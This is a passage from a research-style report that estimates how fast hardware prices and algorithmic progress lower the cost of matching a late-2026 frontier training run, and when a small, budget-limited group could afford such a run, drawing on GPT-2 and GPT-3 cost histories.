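Many developers may not have made this saving yet. Denain and Wu found only one model in their sample, MiniMax-M2, whose developer reported training in 8 bits. But each step down in precision gives the saving only once, and few steps remain below 8 bits. Anyone who adds the saving to h for three years should therefore remove it afterwards.

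### Why rents can rise while chips improve

Epoch AI's trend tracks the price of buying a chip new, but small groups usually rent, and rental prices can move in the opposite direction. 정 reports that the rent for an H100 rose 22% between early August and early September 2026, from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour, even though the chip was four years old and two newer generations existed. Companies that couldn't get enough of the newer chips went back to the old ones.

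The rent for a chip depends on how much customers will pay for the last one available, whatever it cost to make. Supply can't respond quickly, because a very large data centre takes about two years to build, so when demand jumps, customers bid against each other for existing chips. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand chips of every type had sold out by early 2026, and that customers who had secured some were keeping them despite the higher prices. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) identifies Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause of a roughly 30% rise in rents by May.

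During a shortage, most of the benefit of better chips goes to their owners. In September 2026, the newer B200 rented for $6.75 an hour, just over twice as much as an H100. Epoch AI counts the closely related GB200 as about 2.5 H100s. If the B200 is about as fast as the GB200, renting one bought only around 23% more computation per dollar than renting an H100. Buying a GB200 provided 76% more computation per dollar than buying an H100.

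Renting an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023, and in September 2026 a B200 supplied the equivalent of an H100-hour for about $2.67. That is an improvement of roughly 4% a year for renters, compared with 49% for buyers. The comparison is unfavorable to renters because it sets a one-year contract against a volatile trading price near its peak. A comparison made in October 2025, when an H100-hour cost $1.70, would have made renters seem to be doing very well.

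Shortages end, and rents can then drop quickly, as they did when they fell from $3 to $1.70. Over five years or more, the trend in purchase prices is the better guide to rents, because owners who charge far more than their chips cost will attract competitors. But rents could easily stay flat for a group that wants to train in 2027 or 2028. The table projects the cost of the $190 million run under each assumption, in constant dollars and with no further change in precision or algorithms.

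| Years after late 2026 | Renters' record since 2023 (h = 1.04) | Low trend (h = 1.36) | Central trend (h = 1.49) | High trend (h = 1.66) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $183 million | $140 million | $128 million | $115 million |
| 3 | $169 million | $76 million | $58 million | $42 million |
| 5 | $156 million | $41 million | $26 million | $15 million |

Even on the high trend, the run still costs three times the $5 million team's budget after five years. On the central trend, better chips alone would take about nine years to bring the cost down to $5 million. For a small group to afford the run much sooner, the number of operations has to fall as well.

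## Estimating how fast algorithms cut the computation needed

The other part of the yearly cost reduction is a, the factor by which the computation needed for a fixed capability falls each year. Small errors in estimating a compound quickly over several years. Five years of progress would cut the computation 32-fold if a is 2 and nearly 7,800-fold if a is 6.

The compute-equivalent gain of a single change of method is the factor by which it reduces the computation needed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write this gain as a function f(C). If the old method reaches some performance with C operations, the new one reaches it with C ÷ f(C). Most studies treat f as a constant, which would mean that a method that halves the computation needed for a small run also halves it for an enormous one. Gundlach and colleagues think this assumption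 is badly wrong, which matters a lot for small groups.

### Matching an old result with less computation

The most direct way to measure *a* is to pick an old result and count the operations that newer methods need to reproduce it. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times fewer operations, which is a halving about every 16 months, or an *a* of 1.7.

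Epoch AI's later figure of nine months is very uncertain. Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who worked on it, reports a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to values of *a* from 1.4 to 8. The estimated pace can also vary about tenfold depending on whether the researcher measures it at an easy or a difficult level of accuracy.

For language models, researchers usually choose a narrow band of capability, plot the computation used for each model in it against release date, and measure the slope. Aaron Scher used this method in 2025 and found a median reduction of 16-fold a year. Each band contains only a handful of models, so the method sometimes produces nonsense. Epoch AI mentions one capability threshold at which the apparent reduction was 30,000-fold a year. Comparing just two models can give an even larger figure. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok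 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computation. If that fivefold drop were repeated every month, the computation needed would fall 244-million-fold in a year.

A comparison over a longer period gives a more believable estimate. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training computation as GPT-3 but scores far higher on the MMLU exam. Epoch AI uses older GPT models to work out how much extra computation a gain of that size used to require, and estimates from this that *a* is between 2 and 5.

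### Fitting an equation to many models

Statistical methods use all the models at once. In simplified form, the researcher assumes that

performance = g(C × a^t),

where C is training compute, t is the number of years since some starting date, and g is a scaling law. A fitting program then finds the a that best explains the data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did something like this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the computation needed halved about every eight months. This makes a a little under 3, and the total saving over the period about 22,000-fold.

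C and t rise together because newer models nearly always use more computation, which makes it hard to separate the effect of bigger runs from the effect of better methods. The equation also assumes, falsely, that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this could push the estimate in either direction, and that methods might be improving as much as nine times more slowly than estimated, so that the computation needed would halve every six years instead of every eight months. Ho has since called this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

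Ho and colleagues tried to get around the problem in December 2025 with the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's capability score follows

C_m = k × ln(F_m) + b,

where F_m is its training compute, k is how much capability extra computation buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within one family, such as Meta's Llama 2, because a developer trains the members of a family with much the same methods. The average was 0.168, so ten times as much computation adds about 0.39 units of capability. They then subtracted the contribution of computation from the scores of frontier models and found that b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed score therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

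The result depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | a (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7 to 50) |

A low k raises a in two ways. Better algorithms must account for more of the frontier's progress, and each unit of progress is equivalent to more computation. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. Each family has only four models, so one unusual model could change the result a lot.

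They also followed the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones. These models got the most out of their computation, and they give an a of about 9, with estimates from 3 to 40. This figure may be closer to what a small group needs, since the group would copy the most efficient recipe available, not the most expensive one.

| Estimate for language models | Central value of a | Range |
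|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Scher (2025), overall guess | 20 | 2 to 200 (80% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Anson Ho's overall guess (2026) | 10 | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post, adds a guess of about 4 from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Several methods give estimates between 3 and 10, which is somewhat reassuring, but they all rely on outside guesses of training compute. A threefold error in those guesses, like the one Anthropic's disclosure revealed, matters less over a decade than over a year or two.

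### Removing innovations one at a time

If algorithms improved 22,000-fold, researchers should be able to identify the improvements. Gundlach and colleagues looked for them with ablation experiments, in which a researcher replaces one component of a modern system with its older equivalent and measures how much more computation the system needs to reach the same loss.

They started with a small Transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its components one by one. Most of the modern versions cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and some saved almost nothing. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM (the leading design before the Transformer), predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold.

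Some advances were too hard to test this way, so Gundlach and colleagues took figures from other studies. They included factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only a few of a model's many sub-networks for each token, about 3 for better datasets, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the total to 76-fold, nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

They say the gap exists because they measured the savings in tiny training runs, and the most important advances save much more in large ones.

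### Savings that grow with the size of the run

To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. To reach a fairly poor loss, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM. To reach a better loss, which takes a larger run, it needed 29 times less. Extrapolating the two trends to the largest runs of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, gives a 77-fold reduction. By contrast, modern Transformers and ones with 2017-style components improved with size at almost the same rate, so the newer components reduce computation by about the same proportion at every size tested.

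The other large scale-dependent improvement was a correction to a scaling law. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published advice on how to divide a computing budget between more parameters and more text. Two years later, the Chinchilla study found that this advice put too little of the budget into text. For small runs, the older advice works about as well as Chinchilla's, but it wastes more and more computation as runs grow.

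Gundlach and colleagues combined these results for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, typical of notable models in 2023:

| Improvement | Saving at 1.3 × 10^22 operations |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold |
| Chinchilla's correction | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

From 2012 to 2023, this gives an a of about 2.1. For a run of only 10^16 operations, the total gain might be 20-fold, or an a of about 1.3. At that size, algorithms would have helped less than better chips.

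The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The totals are extrapolated from experiments on models that fit on a single chip to runs many thousands of times larger. They are also sensitive to how well the LSTMs performed, and few people have worked on scaling LSTMs, so a better-tuned one might have narrowed the gap.

Any estimate of a also depends on the older method used for comparison. Suppose developers keep training mixture-of-experts Transformers with more computation each year, without inventing anything else. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage keeps widening, but it doesn't grow at all compared with an ordinary Transformer if the gain over that is a constant twofold, as Gundlach and colleagues assume. A group trying to match a late-2026 model needs improvements on the methods of late 2026. The Transformer's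 growing lead over the LSTM doesn't help, since the model the group wants to match is already a Transformer.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses an earlier version of the same results to separate the two effects. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months (*a* = 3.3 per year) if runs grew as they actually did, but only every 13 months (*a* = 1.9) if they stayed at 10^18 operations. The switch to the Transformer still accounts for most of the slower rate. Forethought suspects that these figures understate the effect of scale, since other studies have found that mixture-of-experts designs also save more computation in larger runs.

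In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide algorithmic advances into compute-independent ones, which save a similar proportion of computation at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even hurt until training runs are large. From published results, they estimate that the Transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 20 to 50 and mixture-of-experts by a factor of 7 to 11. They class both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances they studied each cut it by less than a factor of two.

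They also trained language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters to test the distinction. A figure below 1 means the advance made training less efficient.

| Advance | Expected type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
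| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |

The two compute-dependent advances improved with model size, but neither became useful. Multi-query attention is a poor test because its main purpose is to make finished models cheaper to run. More surprisingly, the supposedly compute-independent advances lost much of their value when the model roughly doubled in size. Two model sizes can't establish a trend, but if the pattern continued, some advances would help small runs more than large ones.

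The usual accounting can completely miss a saving such as FlashAttention's. FlashAttention speeds up training by moving less data around inside the chip, and it cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. The saving isn't part of a, because the number of operations doesn't fall, or of h, because the chip's advertised speed doesn't change. It appears as higher utilisation, which an estimator has to adjust separately.

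Discovering these advances may also require large runs. Henry Josephson, who worked on the study with Sanderson, argues that the algorithms that improve capabilities most at scale also take the most computation to find and test. If he is right, a small group would have to wait for larger developers to publish them or let them leak.

### What scale-dependence does to a small group's forecast

Davidson illustrates scale-dependence with a hypothetical advance that cuts the computation needed 1.1-fold in a run of 10^20 operations and 4-fold in a run of 10^25. The $5 million team is much closer to the second case, because at the late-2026 price its whole budget buys a run of 2.6 × 10^24 operations. That is about 200 times the size for which Gundlach and colleagues calculated their 3,360-fold total. At that scale, the team would get most of the benefit of a Transformer or a mixture-of-experts design,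 and the very low rates of progress at 10^16 operations don't apply to it.

Scale-dependence still slows the team down, because the run it needs shrinks each year while the leaders' runs grow. Suppose the saving from Davidson's advance rises by the same factor with each tenfold increase in the size of the run, including beyond 10^25 operations, and that one new advance like it arrives every year. The leader's run and the run needed to match the frontier of late 2026 both start at 10^26 operations. The leader's run then grows fivefold a year, while each advance shrinks the run needed to match the 2026 frontier.

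| Year | Leader's run before the advance | Saving for the leader | Run needed to match the 2026 frontier | Saving on that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^26 | 5.2-fold | 10^26 | 5.2-fold |
| 2 | 5 × 10^26 | 6.2-fold | 1.9 × 10^25 | 4.3-fold |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 7.4-fold | 4.5 × 10^24 | 3.7-fold |
| All three years | | 239-fold | | 82-fold |

Measuring progress on the leader's runs would give an a of 6.2, but the cost of matching the 2026 frontier would have fallen only 4.3-fold a year. After three years, the forecast cost would be too low by a factor of nearly three. A university laboratory that stayed at 10^20 operations would have become only a third more efficient over the whole period.

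Davidson thinks that scale-dependence distorts companies' own estimates much less than this, though he was addressing whether AI systems that automate AI research could improve explosively without more chips. A historical study may compare how a method invented for small runs performs at that scale and in runs a thousand times larger, while a company probably compares its newest model with the one before, and its runs may have grown only threefold in between.

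In Davidson's invented example, that comparison gives an efficiency gain of about 3. To remove the effect of scale, the company would train a model with its 2026 algorithms but only as much computation as it used in 2025, then work out how much computation the 2025 algorithms would need to match that model. Davidson supposes this would give a gain of 2.5. He wants companies to publish the real figures, because outsiders cannot tell whether the difference between the two gains is that small.

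If he is right, a company's estimate is a fairly good guide to the next year. It is less reliable for a small group's long-range forecast, because the difference between 3 and 2.5 a year compounds to a factor of 2.5 over five years. Davidson also holds the size of the run constant, which is too generous for a fixed target because the run needed to reach it shrinks each year.

There is some evidence that scale isn't the main source of recent gains. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Anthropic's disclosure fits this, since some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 probably took fewer operations to train than the largest models of 2025.

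### Better data and reinforcement learning

Better training data is a likely candidate. Over the past several years, developers have moved from lightly filtered web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at particular skills. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if a were 10, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. The two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Epoch AI cites an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data.

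Gains from better data are hard to measure with ablation experiments, because loss is hard to compare between models trained on different datasets, and Gundlach and colleagues didn't try. They cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though its creators claimed a tenfold gain for their own newer dataset. Such gains may not carry over to large runs. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering the data helped small runs but became less useful as computation increased, until it was better not to filter.

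Some of the savings from data also come from shifting computation to another model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, while using about 3% of its training computation. That looks like an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, but it excludes the computation used to train BERT. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate for this reason.

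A bigger problem is that estimates based on pretraining loss leave out reinforcement learning. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o3 is 0.74 units ahead of GPT-4o, although the two models have nearly identical pretraining loss. Based on Ho and colleagues' average k, achieving that improvement without reinforcement learning would have taken about 80 times as much computation.

This doesn't mean that reinforcement learning made training 80 times more efficient, because reinforcement learning itself uses computation, and developers rarely say how much. Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that the gain from early reasoning models was roughly tenfold on certain science and mathematics benchmarks. These models also cost more to run.

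Anthropic has given an informal figure of threefold a year for improvements made after pretraining, without explaining where it came from. Ho tries to include these improvements in a guess of tenfold a year for the overall rate, which is one reason that guess is higher than most of the others.

It is uncertain whether a small group would benefit equally. A model learns from reinforcement only if it sometimes succeeds, and a weak model may never solve a hard task. Forethought therefore thinks it rather likely that the gains depend on scale, but no study has measured them across a wide enough range of training runs to confirm this.

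### Values for the running example

No study has measured the value of *a* needed to forecast for the $5 million team. That value would have to include data and reinforcement learning, start from the methods of late 2026 and allow for a shrinking run.

Ho and colleagues' estimate of 6 is the best starting point because it uses finished models and fairly recent data. Allowing for the shrinking run lowered a from 6.2 to 4.3 in the invented example above, and a similar reduction here gives a central value of about 4. A low value of 2 is close to Gundlach and colleagues' result and to Forethought's figure for runs of constant size. Ho's guess of 10 can serve as the high value, but it may be too low for the next year or two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October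 2025, probably in large part because AI now does some of the research.

| Years after late 2026 | a = 2 | a = 4 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 10^23 |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^22 | 10^21 |

These are the operations needed to match a model that takes 10^26 to train today. The last figure in the high column, 10^21, is hard to believe. At the late-2026 price, a run of that size costs about $1,900, so a hobbyist could train the equivalent of today's frontier models even if chips never improved. A rate of 10 is plausible for a year or two, but a five-year forecast that uses it is much less trustworthy than one that uses 2 or 4.

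## Calculating when a small group can afford today's frontier training

The price of a training run and the rate at which that price falls are enough to calculate a waiting time. If a run costs S dollars today and its cost falls by a factor of e each year, it will cost S ÷ e^t after t years. A group with B dollars can afford the run once the cost has dropped to B. Setting S ÷ e^T equal to B and taking logarithms gives

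T = ln(S ÷ B) ÷ ln(e).

(As before, e stands for the yearly cost reduction, h × a. It isn't the mathematical constant 2.718.)

In the original version of the running example, the run costs $140 million and the group has $5 million, so the cost must fall 28-fold. If h is 1.4 and a is 3, then e is 4.2 and T is 3.33 ÷ 1.44, or about 2.3 years. If a is 6, T is about 1.6 years, so doubling the yearly progress in algorithms shortens the wait by only nine months. With the late-2026 price of $190 million and the central values of 1.49 for h and 4 for a, T is 2.0 years. For the $500 million start-up, T is negative, so it can already afford the run.

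### How sensitive the waiting time is

The table gives T in years for a $190 million run. The three values of e combine an h of 1.49 with an a of 2, 4 or 10.

| Money available | Required fall in cost | e = 3 | e = 6 | e = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million, all for the final run | 4-fold | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| $5 million, all for the final run | 38-fold | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| $5 million, minus staff | 95-fold | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
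| $5 million, minus staff and experiments (MiniMax's ratio) | 420-fold | 5.5 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| $5 million, minus staff and experiments (OpenAI's ratio) | 990-fold | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

The wait depends on the logarithm of the price, so even large errors in the price change it fairly little. When e is 6, a run that costs twice the estimate makes the group wait less than five months longer. An error in e matters more, since halving it from 6 to 3 lengthens every wait by nearly two-thirds. Counting staff and experiments as well as the final run adds 1.3 years to the central estimate, assuming MiniMax's ratio of experiments to final runs.

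Even if a were 60, the highest result in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year*, a group putting all $5 million into the run would still wait about ten months. If a is 4 but rents improve only 4% a year, as they have since 2023, the same group would wait two and a half years instead of two.

T is also the date when training can start. A 100-day run adds more than three months before the group has a model.

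### The falling price of GPT-2

The best record of the falling cost of training a language model comes from GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former director of AI, has reproduced it several times in public projects. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes his estimate that the original training cost about $43,000, based on using 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week at $8 an hour each. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* covers his 2024 version. Willison's *nanochat* (2025) describes the successor to that version, and Karpathy's project page, also called *nanochat*, lists the later records.

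| Date | Training time | Cost | What it matched | Yearly fall since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 168 hours | $43,000 | The original GPT-2 | |
| 2024 | 24 hours | $672 | Accuracy on one benchmark, HellaSwag | 2.3-fold |
| October 2025 | 12 hours | $288 | Slightly better than GPT-2 | 2.3-fold |
| January 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 | CORE, a score combining 22 tests | 2.5-fold |
| March 2026 | 2.02 hours | $48 | CORE | 2.6-fold |

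These prices are all for the full GPT-2, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. A few weeks before the $672 run, Karpathy reproduced the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters, for $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). Using that figure for the full model would understate its price by a factor of more than thirty.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up to the ablation study by Gundlach and colleagues, breaks down the fall in cost from roughly $50,000 in 2019 to $672 in 2024. Cheaper hardware contributed a factor of about 11. Training also took about 3 times fewer operations, because the data was better and the same text was no longer repeated around ten times. That leaves a factor of about 2.25 for everything else, such as keeping the chips busier. But the hardware figure relies on the H100's 8-bit speed. At 16 bits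 it would be half as large, and the unexplained remainder would double.

Hardware has contributed very little to the fall in cost since 2024, because Karpathy has kept using eight H100s and their rent has fallen only from $28 to $24 an hour. Nearly all of the 14-fold fall came from cutting the run from 24 hours to two. Switching to a dataset from Nvidia shortened the run from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Using 8-bit arithmetic can in theory halve the cost, but Karpathy's switch to it, made alongside a change in model size, saved only 4%.

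The formula would have worked well for GPT-2. In 2020, a forecaster could have used a = 1.7 from the AlexNet result and h = 1.4 from the long record of chip prices to predict when GPT-2 would cost $100 to train. The cost had to fall 430-fold, which gives T = 7.0 years and a forecast of 2026. Karpathy got the cost below $100 in January 2026. With a = 3, the forecast would have been 2023, a year before even the $672 run.

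Some of this accuracy is luck, because the date also depended on when people started trying. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied a public contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. Ideas imported from existing papers and software contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and newly invented ones 1.6. Many of these ideas already existed, but nobody had combined them for this task. The cost of a capability with commercial or military value could fall faster than GPT-2's, because people would probably work harder to cut it.

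GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards. Karpathy's version takes about 4 × 10^19 operations to train, 2.5 million times fewer than the running example. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, says some of its tricks probably work only at that size. Others also work on much larger models. Muon, a training method invented for the contest, was used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

### The falling price of GPT-3

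GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, which makes it a more relevant case, but its price record is shorter. Pilz and colleagues cite a tenfold fall in cost between 2020 and 2022, or 3.2-fold a year, which rests on a projection. In September 2022, Venigalla and Li, in *Mosaic LLMs*, measured how fast MosaicML's system could train and used Chinchilla's scaling law to design a cheaper model, with 30 billion parameters instead of 175 billion and 610 billion training tokens instead of 300 billion. Before they had finished training it, they predicted a slightly lower loss than GPT-3's (2.071 against 2.078) with 65% fewer operations, for about $450,000.

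MosaicML released a finished model of that size in June 2023. According to Databricks' *MPT-30B*, it beat GPT-3 on six of nine tests and used 60% as many operations. In VentureBeat's *MosaicML challenges OpenAI with its new open source language model*, MosaicML's chief executive put the cost at $700,000. That is down from $4.6 million three years earlier, a fall of only 1.9-fold a year. An outside customer would have paid roughly $900,000 at MosaicML's list price for the older A100 chip.

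But MosaicML trained the model on more than a trillion tokens, far more than it had planned, so it probably spent more than it needed to match GPT-3. GPT-3's own cost is also uncertain. VentureBeat puts it at "tens of millions of dollars", and if it was $20 million, the cost of matching GPT-3 fell about threefold a year.

*Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, a post from around early 2024, produces a higher estimate without a training run. It multiplies the savings from several known techniques by a guessed factor of 3.5 for OpenAI's unpublished methods. It concludes that OpenAI could match GPT-3 with 170 times fewer operations than four years earlier, which makes *a* about 3.6. Without the unpublished methods, an outsider would need about 49 times fewer operations, and *a* would be about 2.6.

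In the cases that ended in a real model, costs fell two- to fourfold a year, including 3.8-fold for the image classifier. These rates are closer to the table's slow column than to its central one. (DeepSeek's figure of under $6 million for its V3 model is disputed, partly because it covers only the final run.) If costs fell 2.5-fold a year, as they did for GPT-2, a group that could spend all $5 million on the run would wait 4.0 years. A group that also had to pay for staff and experiments, at MiniMax's ratio of those expenses to the cost of the run, would wait 6.6 years.

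Two considerations still favor keeping the central value. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 comparisons leave out reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress, and AI now does some of the research that makes training cheaper. A reasonable forecast gives the two columns about equal weight. A $5 million team that copies known methods would wait between 2.6 and 5.5 years, so it could start training between 2029 and 2032.

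### Barriers that money doesn't remove at once

These dates hold only if a group can turn its money into a working model as efficiently as anyone else. But few people know how to train a frontier model, and most of them already work for the leading developers.

The reproduction costs above leave out this expertise. Karpathy's $48, for example, doesn't include anyone's time. METR (2026) later estimated that each further 1% speed-up in the GPT-2 contest costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that rate, halving the training time would cost about $175,000, for a run that already costs less than a dollar in computing. A small group can afford today's efficient methods only because other people paid to develop them and published the results.

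AI agents could eventually supply some of the missing expertise. By April 2026, four of the contest's 77 records were credited jointly to an agent and a person. One agent had also found that the compiled code ignored a setting, a bug people had missed for months. In METR's preliminary tests that July, though, agents were more cost-effective than people only on budgets of up to about $3,000.

Data is a similar obstacle. Anyone reproducing GPT-2 can download a better dataset than OpenAI had in 2019. But a group trying to match a late-2026 model would also need reinforcement learning tasks with reliable scoring, and it can't download the thousands that Anthropic uses.

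The group also has to find the chips. In the central case with all $5 million available, it would start a run of 6 × 10^24 operations around the end of 2028. The run would need the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s for 100 days, all available at once and connected by fast links. During a shortage like the one in early 2026, rental companies may not have a cluster that size to spare. Even MosaicML, whose business was training large models, moved its 30-billion-parameter run between several clusters over two months as chips became available. The group could instead use about 630 chips for nine months, but it would get its model nearly six months later.

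Training runs on large clusters also fail. Venigalla and Li describe a run on 128 chips that froze after a hardware failure, and another on 64 chips in which the loss jumped. They restarted both from a saved copy, and changed the order of the data in the second. An inexperienced team might not recognise such a problem until it had wasted weeks of computing, and it would have no money for a second attempt.

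The estimate could also be wrong about which improvements help a small group. The central value of a, 4, already includes a rough allowance for advances that mainly help larger runs. If their effect were stronger than this allowance assumes and a were only 3, a group that could spend all $5 million on the run would wait 2.4 years instead of 2.0.

The forecast would change far more if a trend stopped. Suppose that after one year, the leaders start keeping useful advances in algorithms secret from outsiders. The cost of the run would have fallen from $190 million to $32 million, and only better chips could reduce it further. With computing power per dollar growing 49% a year, that would take another 4.6 years, for a total wait of 5.6 years instead of 2.0. Epoch AI thinks the trends behind frontier training, including more cost-effective chips, will probably continue through 2030, but the slower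 forecasts in the table run past that date.

The formula can also give a date that is too late for a narrow capability. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10^20 operations to train, and that specialised biological models could be dangerous without being expensive. At the late-2026 price, a training run of that size costs about $190. A small group can already afford that, so it would be limited only by expertise and data.

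## Separating the price of using a capability from the price of training it

The best-known figures for how fast AI gets cheaper are much higher than the rates behind these waiting times. Epoch AI's latest is 13-fold a year, and an earlier estimate went as high as 900-fold. Both measure what customers pay to run a finished model (inference), not what a developer pays to train one.

Putting the rates of decline in usage prices into the waiting-time formula therefore gives the wrong date. For the $190 million run and a team with all $5 million available, the wait would be 1.4 years at 13-fold a year and about six months at 900-fold, compared with 3.3 and 2.0 years at the slow and central training rates.

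### Why the two prices fall at different speeds

A developer pays for training once, while customers pay to run the model every time they use it. As a rule of thumb, running a language model takes two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes six per parameter for each token of training text. A smaller model is cheaper to run per token, but it may not be cheaper to train, because the developer can make up for its size by training it on more text.

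MosaicML matched GPT-3 with only 1.7 times fewer training operations. But its model has 30 billion parameters instead of GPT-3's 175 billion, so it needs almost six times fewer operations to generate each token. Distillation, which requires a larger model for the smaller one to learn from, can widen the gap between the savings in training and in use.

Prices can also fall without any technical change. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends in), according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Training a model like Luna had not become any cheaper.

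### How fast the price of use falls

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the 13-fold rate for Epoch AI by looking for the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. At the end of January 2025, scoring 75% cost about $0.30 a question with a new OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, Luna could reach the same score for $0.0004 a question.

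That 725-fold drop is much faster than the average:

| What the rate covers | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 47% | 13-fold |
| Games and puzzles | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| A score that a model has just reached for the first time | 66% | 75-fold |
| The same score two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold |

If the quarterly fall in price slowed evenly from 66% to 32% over two years, the price would drop about 250-fold, compared with about 5,600-fold if the fall stayed at 66%. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. The later rate, a 4.7-fold fall per year, lies between the slow and central rates for training, as expected if shrinking premiums caused much of the early fall, though this doesn't prove that they did.

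Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower fall, of five- to tenfold a year. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price they could find for those tokens, then fitted the equation

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t,

where t is time in years. The logit function stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a small change in score can reflect a large change in ability. At a fixed score, the price falls each year by a factor of exp(−β₂). Their main results leave out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one.

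| Benchmark | All models (90% interval) | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7 (0.7 to 32) | Too little data | Too little data |

The interval for programming is so wide that prices may not have fallen at all. The open-weight figures are more informative about technology, because any company can host a downloadable model and competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. After removing the gains from cheaper chips, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms. That rate is near some of the estimates of *a* for training, but part of the fall may come from smaller models that were no cheaper to train.

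The published rates differ partly because researchers price different things:

| Source | Period | Price measured | Yearly fall |
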